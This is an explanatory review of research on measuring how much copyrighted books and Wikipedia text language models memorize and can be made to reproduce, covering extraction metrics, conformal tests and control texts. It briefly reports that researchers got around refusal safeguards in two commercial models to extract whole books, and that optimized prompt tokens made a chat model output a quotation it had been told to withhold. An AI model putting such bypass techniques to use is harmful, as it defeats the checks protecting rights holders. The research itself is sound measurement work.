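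An average over many books would hide how much memorization varies from book to book. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, the pirated collection that the books came from, yet it had memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. Models also differed on the same book, with coverage of *The Alchemist* at about 49% for Llama 3.1 70B, 6% for a similar-sized model from Alibaba and 4% for one from DeepSeek.

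Coverage can be low even when a model has memorized much of a book. For Llama 3.1 70B, coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes.

To check for coincidences, the researchers ran the same procedure on four books published after the Llama models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, nothing came near the 0.1% threshold. They also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, on books from Books3. In the one book they describe in detail, Phi 4 reproduced only famous quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible. These results make coincidence a poor explanation for high coverage. The 0.1% threshold is probably stricter than necessary, as later work on calibrating it for individual books confirmed.

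Coverage is a good measure of what a model has memorized, but not of how easily a reader could extract the book. Every prefix comes from the book, so a person using this method would already need to have half the text. Some suffixes would also take about a thousand attempts to generate.

Extracting *Harry Potter* required none of this. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B the first six tokens of the opening line, then used beam search to continue from the model's own output. They intervened only to insert chapter headings where the model would otherwise have stopped. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity of 0.992, where 1 means identical. An exact comparison would still have failed, because the two texts differed in spacing, capitalization and the marking of italics.

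### Adding up the near matches

Probabilistic extraction still requires an exact match to the suffix. If a model usually writes a passage with one comma missing, the probability of the exact text may be close to zero. Adding up the probabilities of all the nearly identical texts would solve this, but there are far too many of them. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, replacing up to two tokens of a 50-token suffix gives more than a trillion possibilities. Generating continuations and counting the close ones works, but may take about 100,000 attempts per passage.

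In March 2026, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* presented a method that needs less computing. At each step, the program extends each of the 20 most probable partial continuations with its 40 most probable next tokens, then keeps the 20 most probable results. At the last step it keeps them all, which gives up to 800 complete continuations. It discards any that differ from the true suffix by more than five token edits and adds up the probabilities of the rest. The total is a lower bound, because the search may have dropped other close matches. The method takes about as much computing as generating 20 continuations.

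An early Llama model with 13 billion parameters gave the exact suffix of one passage from *The Great Gatsby* a probability of 14.3%. Greedy decoding produced a slightly different version, so the ordinary prefix test would have counted the passage as not extracted. But the model had at least a 71.6% chance of writing a near match to the original.

The researchers also tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on passages from 10,000 Wikipedia articles that it had trained on. The table shows the share that counted as extracted under each rule.

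| How the continuation counts | Exact match | Up to five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding produces it | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Its probability is at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Either change alone more than doubles the exact greedy result, and the two together raise it about fourfold. On Wikipedia text newer than the model, the rates stayed close to zero, so the extra matches are unlikely to be coincidences. The effect of allowing edits varies a lot between models. Under greedy decoding, OLMo 2 had fewer than two approximate matches for every exact one, while Google reported 24 for Gemma 3.

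For Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 of the 4,324 extracted passages counted only because the researchers allowed edits. Of these, 1,289 had zero probability of being generated exactly, because at least one correct token was not among the model's 40 most probable choices. In one typical case, the only difference was a space after a dash, and the near match had a probability of 78%. The passages overlap, so the 1,606 count some of the book's text more than once.

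Allowing five edits in 50 tokens can leave a longest exact run of just eight tokens, if the edits are evenly spread. A run that short would not be evidence of memorization on its own, but 45 correct tokens in the right order within a single short passage are.

### Commercial models and the 100-word minimum

These methods need the probability of each token, which companies that sell access to their models usually do not reveal. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short piece of a book's opening, asked it to continue, then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, but the researchers had to get around safeguards in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

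The output could be tens of thousands of words long, with small differences throughout. To measure how much of it came from the book, the researchers developed a score called near-verbatim recall. It takes five steps:

1. Find runs of words that are identical in the book and the output and come in the same order.
2. Join neighbouring runs if at most two words separate them in either text, and the two gaps differ by no more than one word.
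3. Discard any block with fewer than 20 matching words.
4. Join the remaining blocks if at most ten words separate them, and the two gaps differ by no more than three words.
5. Discard any block with fewer than 100 matching words.

The score is the number of matching words in the remaining blocks, excluding words in the gaps, divided by the number of words in the book.

Suppose an output contains runs of 60, 30 and 25 words from a book, with one wrong word after the first run and six after the second. Step 2 joins the first two runs into a block of 90. That block and the run of 25 pass step 3, and step 4 joins them into a block of 115 words, which all count. If the last run had only 15 words, step 3 would remove it. The remaining 90 words would fail step 5, and none of the text would count.

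The 100-word minimum is about 133 tokens, more than two and a half times the usual 50. But the method allows inexact matches, so in principle a 100-word block could consist of many exact runs, each well short of 50 tokens, with a wrong word or two between them. Ahmed and colleagues chose a long minimum because they did not know what the models had trained on.

The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

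| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block (words) | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

These figures are not a reliable ranking of how much each model had memorized, because each comes from a single run, the settings differed between models, and the researchers mostly report the run that extracted the most. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4% (about 3,200 words) reflects the refusal as well as what it had memorized.

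The researchers tried 13 books, and most attempts yielded 10% or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the exception, reproducing at least 94% of four books: *Harry Potter*, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. The last two are in the public domain in the United States. A low percentage of a long book can still be a lot of text. For example, Grok 3 reproduced 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, or about 3,700 words.

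The long minimum match length also excluded text that only resembled a book. GPT-4.1 continued *A Game of Thrones* with the right characters and much of the plot, but worded it differently and scored zero. As a control, the researchers tested a novel published in July 2025, after all four models were trained. None of the models completed the opening, so there was no long text on which to test the rules for joining blocks. But whatever those rules are, thousands of nearly identical words in a row are hard to explain without memorization.

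The 95.8% for Claude and the 96.3% for Llama 3.1 70B measure different things. Claude produced its text in order from one short opening. The Llama figure adds up separate 50-token pieces, each of which followed a real prefix and might have come out only once in a thousand attempts.

### Five-word matches after finetuning

A second study of commercial models used a much shorter minimum match length and reported results that look just as dramatic. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) finetuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 (trained them further on a small set of examples) to expand plot summaries into full prose. They then gave the models summaries of passages from other books and generated 100 versions of each passage. In their main experiment, the finetuning examples came only from Haruki Murakami's novels, and the test books were by 32 other authors.

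The study reports the share of a book's words that lie inside a matching run of at least five words in any of the versions. The share averaged 48.5% over the 51 test books and three models, and was between 85% and 90% for some books. The longest run had more than 460 words.

Cooper and colleagues criticized this paper, cited as "Liu et al., 2026", in July 2026. They list it with three other papers, including the 2023 study by Karamolegkou and colleagues, as examples of work that claims extraction based on very short matches or uses prompts that reveal the text. They do not specify in that passage which fault applies to which paper. Later they fault all four for relying on short matches without running the same test on comparable text that the model had not seen.

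The objection to short matches has some force. Five words are about seven tokens, and the 2021 deduplication study found that matches shorter than ten tokens were common in ordinary text. Generating 100 versions of every passage gives a model many chances to hit on the same five words. Liu and colleagues published a breakdown by length, which makes it possible to estimate the average for longer minimums:

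| Shortest run that counts | Approximate share of an average book |
|---|---|
| 5 words | 48.5% |
| 10 words | 11% |
| 20 words | 6% |
| 50 words | 3% |

On average, more than three-quarters of the reported coverage consists of runs of five to nine words, but books differ widely. In GPT-4o's output, runs of more than 50 words cover 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 43.6% of *The Hunger Games*, more than chance could plausibly produce.

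The study also guards against prompts that reveal the text. The program removes any part of a match that shares five or more words in a row with the prompt. The researchers checked whether summaries that were closer to the original led to longer copies, and found almost no relationship across 73,170 cases. This is good evidence that the summaries did not supply the long passages, but it is less useful for the short ones because the check used only the longest match for each passage. The summaries follow the order of events and contain, on average, 57% of the names in the passage, which could easily help a model produce the same five or six words.

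Other comparisons suggest that luck explains only part of the 48.5%. Before finetuning, GPT-4o covered 7.4% of a book on average when given the same kind of summaries, with no run longer than 26 words. In a test on *The Handmaid's Tale*, finetuning on Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well as finetuning on Murakami's, while finetuning on machine-written stories raised coverage only slightly. The test books also overlapped much less with unrelated books and with text generated for those books.

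These comparisons use only books that the model could have memorized. Unrelated books have different plots and characters, so they would share fewer phrases even without memorization. A closer test would give the finetuned models summaries of a novel published after their training and count five-word matches with it.

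## The 2026 check of short and long matches against text the model never saw

Testing a model only on its training text doesn't show how many of the matches it would have produced without having trained on that text. In 2026, Cooper and colleagues measured this with what they call a matched comparison, running the same test on training text and on similar text written after the model's training. The model cannot have memorized the newer text, so any of it that the model completes correctly is a false positive.

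Earlier studies used other baselines. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues gave the same passages to a different model, GPT-2. The 2024 study of ordinary prompts compared models with human writers. Cooper and colleagues used the same model and changed only the text.

### Wikipedia before and after the cutoff

The 2026 check used OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public. It included 5,000 passages drawn at random from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the model's training data end. Another 5,000 passages, the controls, came from entries dated 2024. The model received the first 50 tokens of each passage and continued it under greedy decoding. The main tests required the next 10 or the next 50 tokens to match exactly, and an appendix covers every length from 1 to 50.

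| Tokens that had to match | Training passages completed | Controls completed | Controls as a share of training passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 58% | 89% |
| 3 | about 32% | about 22% | about 70% |
| 10 | 7.54% | 1.84% | 24% |
| 50 | 0.74% | 0.04% | 5% |

At 10 tokens, the model's success rate on text it had never seen was about a quarter of its success rate on training text. A researcher who tested only the training passages would have attributed the whole 7.54% success rate to memorization. The comparison doesn't show which matching passages the model had memorized and which it had guessed.

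At 50 tokens, 37 training passages matched, but only one of the 5,000 controls did. That is a rate of 0.02%, but the researchers add one to both the number of matching controls and the total, which doubles it to 0.04%. The matching control turned out to contain text from before the cutoff, so it was not a real false positive. With no other matching controls, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.06%, or 8% of the rate for training passages, but the result is good evidence that 50 tokens is long enough for Wikipedia prose.

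The 24% at 10 tokens may be somewhat too high. The researchers left contaminated controls in the main comparison, and some of the 10-token matches may also come from older text that a 2024 entry reused.

Both rates fall as the required match gets longer, and the rate for controls falls faster, but Cooper and colleagues do not identify a length between 10 and 50 tokens at which false positives disappear. The study therefore doesn't show whether 25 tokens, which the 2021 and 2023 studies doubled to 50, would have been enough. The answer would probably also differ for code or legal boilerplate, which are easier to predict than an encyclopedia.

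In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper reports that actual and prospective plaintiffs had asked about citing the 2026 finetuning study, which counted five-word matches, in copyright cases. Cooper criticizes the study for counting such short matches and for not reporting what its experiments cost. The Wikipedia results support the criticism of short matches, but they can't show how much of the study's coverage was false, because the study used such different texts and prompts.

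### The conformal test

Greedy decoding gives only a yes or a no for each passage. For a finer measure, Cooper and colleagues calculate the probability that sampling would produce the exact continuation, and use this probability as the passage's score. They then compare the score with those of the controls, using a statistical method called a conformal test:

1. Choose the highest acceptable false-positive rate, α, before looking at any scores.
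2. Calculate the scores of N control passages.
3. Calculate the score of the passage under test in exactly the same way.
4. Calculate the passage's p-value from its rank among the controls.
5. Claim that the model memorized the passage if p is no higher than α. Otherwise make no claim.

The p-value is:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the passage) / (N + 1)

Suppose there are 19 controls, and their two highest scores are 0.004 and 0.001. A passage that scores 0.02 is above all the controls, so its p-value is 1/20, or 5%. A passage that scores 0.002 has one control above it, so its p-value is 2/20, or 10%. If α is 5%, the researcher can claim memorization only for the passage that scored 0.02.

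If the passage under test were text the model had never seen, chosen in the same way as the controls, its score would be equally likely to fall in any of the 20 positions, so it would come first by luck one time in 20. Because this reasoning depends only on rank, the researcher doesn't need to know how scores are distributed or decide in advance what counts as a predictable phrase. The exposure score from 2018 was based on a similar idea, ranking a planted number against other numbers of the same form.

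With 5,000 controls and an α of 0.1%, a passage must score higher than the fifth-highest control to pass. The number of controls also limits how strict the test can be. A passage that outscores all 5,000 has a p-value of 1/5,001, about 0.02%, so no passage could pass at a lower α.

The false-positive rate is an average over all the sets of controls the researchers might have drawn. For 95% of such sets, the actual rate at this setting would lie between about 0.03% and 0.2%. The rate also applies to each passage separately, so someone who tested 5,000 passages the model had never seen should expect about five false claims. To keep the chance of even one false claim among them at 0.1%, the researchers calculate they would need about five million controls.

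### Why use a probability instead of a length

At an α of 0.1%, a 10-token continuation needs a probability above 0.95 to count as memorized, while a 50-token continuation needs only about 0.000009, or one in 110,000. Many 10-token continuations are easy to guess, so only a probability near 1 stands out from the controls. Long continuations are so hard to guess that even a small probability is unusual.

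To estimate how much the model has memorized, Cooper and colleagues subtract the false-positive rate from the share of training passages that pass:

calibrated rate = share of training passages above the threshold − false-positive rate

The check found evidence of memorization for 1.06% of passages using 10-token continuations and 2.64% using 50-token ones, even though greedy decoding produced about ten times as many exact matches at 10 tokens. The 2.64% is more than three times the 0.74% that greedy decoding found at 50 tokens because it includes passages that the model would reproduce only occasionally.

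Under a fixed 50-token cutoff, length alone determines whether a match counts, however predictable the text is. A calibrated probability also accounts for predictability. When the tested text and the controls are both formulaic, the controls score higher, which raises the threshold. Short passages can still count, but few do. For single tokens, about 0.5% of the training passages passed at an α of 0.1%.

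The comparison also accounts for prompts that reveal the answer. Cooper and colleagues asked the chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat 3,000 training passages and 3,000 newer ones. It copied 70.1% of the training passages exactly and 70.6% of the newer ones. Because the rates are nearly the same, the copies are not evidence of memorization, and the researchers don't need a separate rule to exclude such prompts.

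The same method helps separate memorization from larger models' general skill at predicting text. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the calibrated rate for 50-token continuations was 7.6% for OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters, 9.1% with 13 billion and 11.4% with 32 billion. Each size had its own threshold, so better prediction alone should not produce this increase. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the calibrated rate was 2.7% for the smallest model and 3.7% for both larger ones.

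### Thresholds for individual books

The conformal test needs passages drawn at random from a large collection, so it isn't suited to measuring how much of a single book a model has memorized. To measure that, Cooper and colleagues paired four books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with newer books by the same authors. They scored overlapping 50-token passages throughout each book, as in the 2025 study of whole books. For each pair, they rounded the highest score in the newer book up to the next power of ten and used the result as the threshold for the older one.

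| Book in the training data | Newer book | Threshold | Share of the older book above it | Share above 100,000 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | Almost none | – |

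The 2025 study required a probability of at least 10⁻³. Over 50 tokens, even a probability of 10⁻²¹ corresponds to an average of about 38% per token, and 10⁻²⁷ to about 29%. No passage of the newer books' own prose was more predictable than this.

These thresholds have no false-positive rate because each is the highest score in a single book, and another book by the same author might have contained a more predictable passage. The thresholds for the four pairs differ by a factor of a million. But the exact threshold matters fairly little for the books with clear signs of memorization. Raising it 100,000-fold lowers the share of *The Da Vinci Code* by 13 percentage points and the shares of the other books by less (last column).

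*Killer Instinct* was in the training data too, but only one of its passages scored above the threshold. A book that fails this test may therefore still have been used for training.

### Memorized text that is out of reach

If sampling produces a passage with probability q, about 3/q attempts give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a q of 10⁻²¹, that is 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second.

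Cooper and colleagues therefore propose a narrower definition of extractable memorization. A passage must score above the threshold set by the controls, and the model must be almost certain to output it within a realistic number of queries, such as 100,000. The table gives the results for *The Da Vinci Code*.

| | Exact text | Up to five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized | 68.5% | at least 51.5% |
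| Obtainable within 100,000 queries | 12.3% | at least 18.7% |

The evidence suggests that the model memorized more than two-thirds of the book, but sampling would yield only about an eighth of it word for word. The figure for memorized text is lower when edits are allowed, even though every exact copy is also a near copy, because the method for counting near copies gives only a lower bound and misses many that the model is unlikely to produce.

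The limit of 100,000 queries applies to each passage, so an attacker would need far more for the whole book. But using beam search instead of sampling, the researchers recovered exact or near copies covering 17.1% of the book, with about as much compute as 20 samples per passage. About 2.3% of the book was text that beam search recovered but sampling would probably not have produced in 100,000 attempts.

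### Text that researchers removed from the training data

Cooper and colleagues also respond to work that they read as a claim that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorization. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model and collected 151,598 training passages for which it could produce the last 25 tokens exactly from the first 25. They deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them.

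This team, which is separate from the one behind the 2026 finetuning study, also tried a stricter deletion, removing any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage. The new model completed about 1% of the passages, most of them easy patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. With the weaker deletion, the passages still completed included famous quotations. The researchers looked for near-duplicates of a few randomly chosen passages and found some for each.

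In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues took texts too recent for a model to have seen and created as many as 2,000 altered copies of each. Some copies had half their tokens replaced with random ones, and others had random changes to capitalization. After further training on these copies, models could often reproduce the original text, even though it shared no long run of tokens with anything they had trained on. Even a model with half a billion parameters succeeded with the random-token version.

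Liu and colleagues conclude that if a text counts as part of the training data only when it shares a run of n tokens with that data, a developer could train on altered copies of the text and truthfully report no overlap. They do not claim that models usually produce long completions without any source.

Cooper and colleagues reply that near-duplicates are effectively training data, so a model that completes a famous quotation from a slightly different copy has memorized it. This is convincing, but it is also largely the explanation Liu and colleagues give for their own results. The two papers disagree more about what to call the models' behavior than about what the models did.

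The 40% is a share of passages that the original model had already completed, and such passages are especially likely to exist in many versions, so it does not show that 40% of long matches are false positives. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the deletion experiment with 1,000 passages that a smaller OLMo 2 model had memorized, and reports that licences and other boilerplate were especially common among the memorized documents. These experiments also usually use a 25-token suffix, which is only half the standard minimum.

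### When training text does no better than new text

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, object more directly to using output as proof. A model can add two numbers correctly without having seen the sum before, and with the right prompt it can produce almost any string. They therefore measure memorization by how many bits a trained model saves when it encodes a passage, compared with a reference model that represents general knowledge of language:

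memorized bits = log₂ P(passage | trained model) − log₂ P(passage | reference model)

If the reference model needs 100 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 40, the trained model has memorized 60 bits of it. A negative difference counts as zero. By this measure, GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, so a model with 1.5 billion parameters can store roughly 675 megabytes.

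Morris and colleagues also tested extraction on models they trained on web text, cut into 64-token passages with an extra step to remove duplicates. Models trained on a small set completed every training passage from its first 32 tokens. As the training set grew, the success rate fell until it was almost the same as for 10,000 passages the models had not seen. They conclude that, with enough deduplicated data, the models' general ability to predict text explains all the successful extractions.

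This is itself a matched comparison, and its result is clearly negative. Cooper and colleagues respond that the unseen passages may have included near-duplicates of training text. That is possible, since the extra step may have removed only exact duplicates, but they do not show how many near-duplicates remained or that there were enough to explain the result.

Their other, stronger reply is that a negative result from one extraction method does not rule out memorization that another method would reveal. Results from Morris and colleagues support this. In some experiments, they could tell training passages from new ones with a score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, even though the model completed none of them.

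The result also differs from most extraction studies because Morris and colleagues removed repeated text, while the passages that attackers recover tend to have many copies in the training data. Their finding is a good reason to doubt a low extraction rate on deduplicated text if nobody has also tested text the model never saw, but it does little to explain how Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce nearly all of a popular novel.

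### Prompts shorter than the text they produce

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, avoid a minimum length in another way. They count a passage as memorized if some prompt with fewer tokens than the passage makes the model produce it exactly:

compression ratio = tokens in the passage / tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it

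A ratio above 1 counts as memorization. A program searches for the prompt by changing its tokens step by step, so the prompt it finds is often gibberish. The idea is that if the prompt is too short to contain the passage, the rest must come from the model.

Schwarzschild and colleagues designed the measure partly for models that may not output what they have memorized when asked. When they told a Llama 2 chat model not to give famous quotations, it refused an ordinary request for one, but it produced a quotation after they added a few optimized tokens to the prompt. A prefix test could have missed this memorization, and it would also have required them to choose prefix and suffix lengths.

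They also ran controls on Pythia models. The search never found a prompt shorter than the text itself for random strings of tokens or for sentences from news articles published after the models' training. With the 1.4-billion-parameter model, it found one for almost half of a set of famous quotations. They acknowledge that a prompt such as "count from 1 to 1000" would give a very high ratio without memorization, but they set such cases aside because they are mainly concerned with creative works.

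Cooper and colleagues tried the method on Llama 2 13B with two quotations from athletes. One was the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", which is 17 tokens long. They found a 14-token prompt for it, a ratio of 1.21. The other was a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training. They found a 22-token prompt for it, a ratio of 1.05. Since the model could not have memorized Brunson's words, they argue that a ratio above 1 is not enough to show memorization.

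The example is weaker evidence than it looks because they had changed the test. In 11 of their 16 runs, the published code accepted a prompt that did not produce the text. They instead accepted a prompt if the quotation's tokens had an average probability of at least 90%. The original definition requires greedy decoding to produce the exact text, but a prompt can pass the new test without meeting that requirement. If every token had a probability of exactly 90%, sampling would produce Brunson's 23 tokens only about 9% of the time.

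The prompt for Brunson's remark also shares many words with it, including "allowed", "worst" and "scenario", while the prompt for Gretzky's remark shares none. Cooper and colleagues suggest that a penalty for shared words might bring Brunson's ratio below 1. We can also learn little about much higher ratios from a single ratio of 1.05, and Schwarzschild and colleagues allow for thresholds stricter than 1.

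The criticism of the controls is more persuasive. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested unseen text only on Pythia, but drew some of their main conclusions from Llama 2 and Phi-1.5. Random strings and news sentences are also poor controls for famous quotations, which are short, catchy and often made up of common words. A better control would test the same model on equally quotable remarks made after its training cutoff.

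### Matched and clean controls

Cooper and colleagues also need controls that the model never saw, even as near-duplicates. A date after the cutoff does not guarantee this, and twelve of their 5,000 Wikipedia controls turned out to contain older text. At the strictest setting, a passage must beat every control, so a single memorized control can hide most of the memorization in the training passages. Removing the twelve controls raised the calibrated rate for 50-token continuations at that setting from 0.44% to 3.06%.

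The problem is worse for books because one quotation can set the threshold for a whole novel. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". Cooper and colleagues used Claude to search the web for the sources of high-scoring passages, and a person checked each passage before the team removed it.

Contaminated controls make the test too cautious, but badly matched ones can produce false claims of memorization. If the controls are harder to predict than the passages under test, the threshold will be too low. The Wikipedia comparison may partly have this problem. Many training documents may discuss the subject of a 2022 entry, while a 2024 entry may be about a person or event that doesn't appear in the training data. The model could then complete more of the older passages using facts it learned from other documents, without having memorized the wording.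 This seems more likely to affect a 10-token match, which may be little more than a name and a date, than a 50-token one.

Sometimes no closely comparable unseen text exists. There are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, for example, so a researcher would have to compare the old ones with recent mysteries by other writers. Cooper and colleagues accept such comparisons if researchers describe the controls and limit their claims accordingly.
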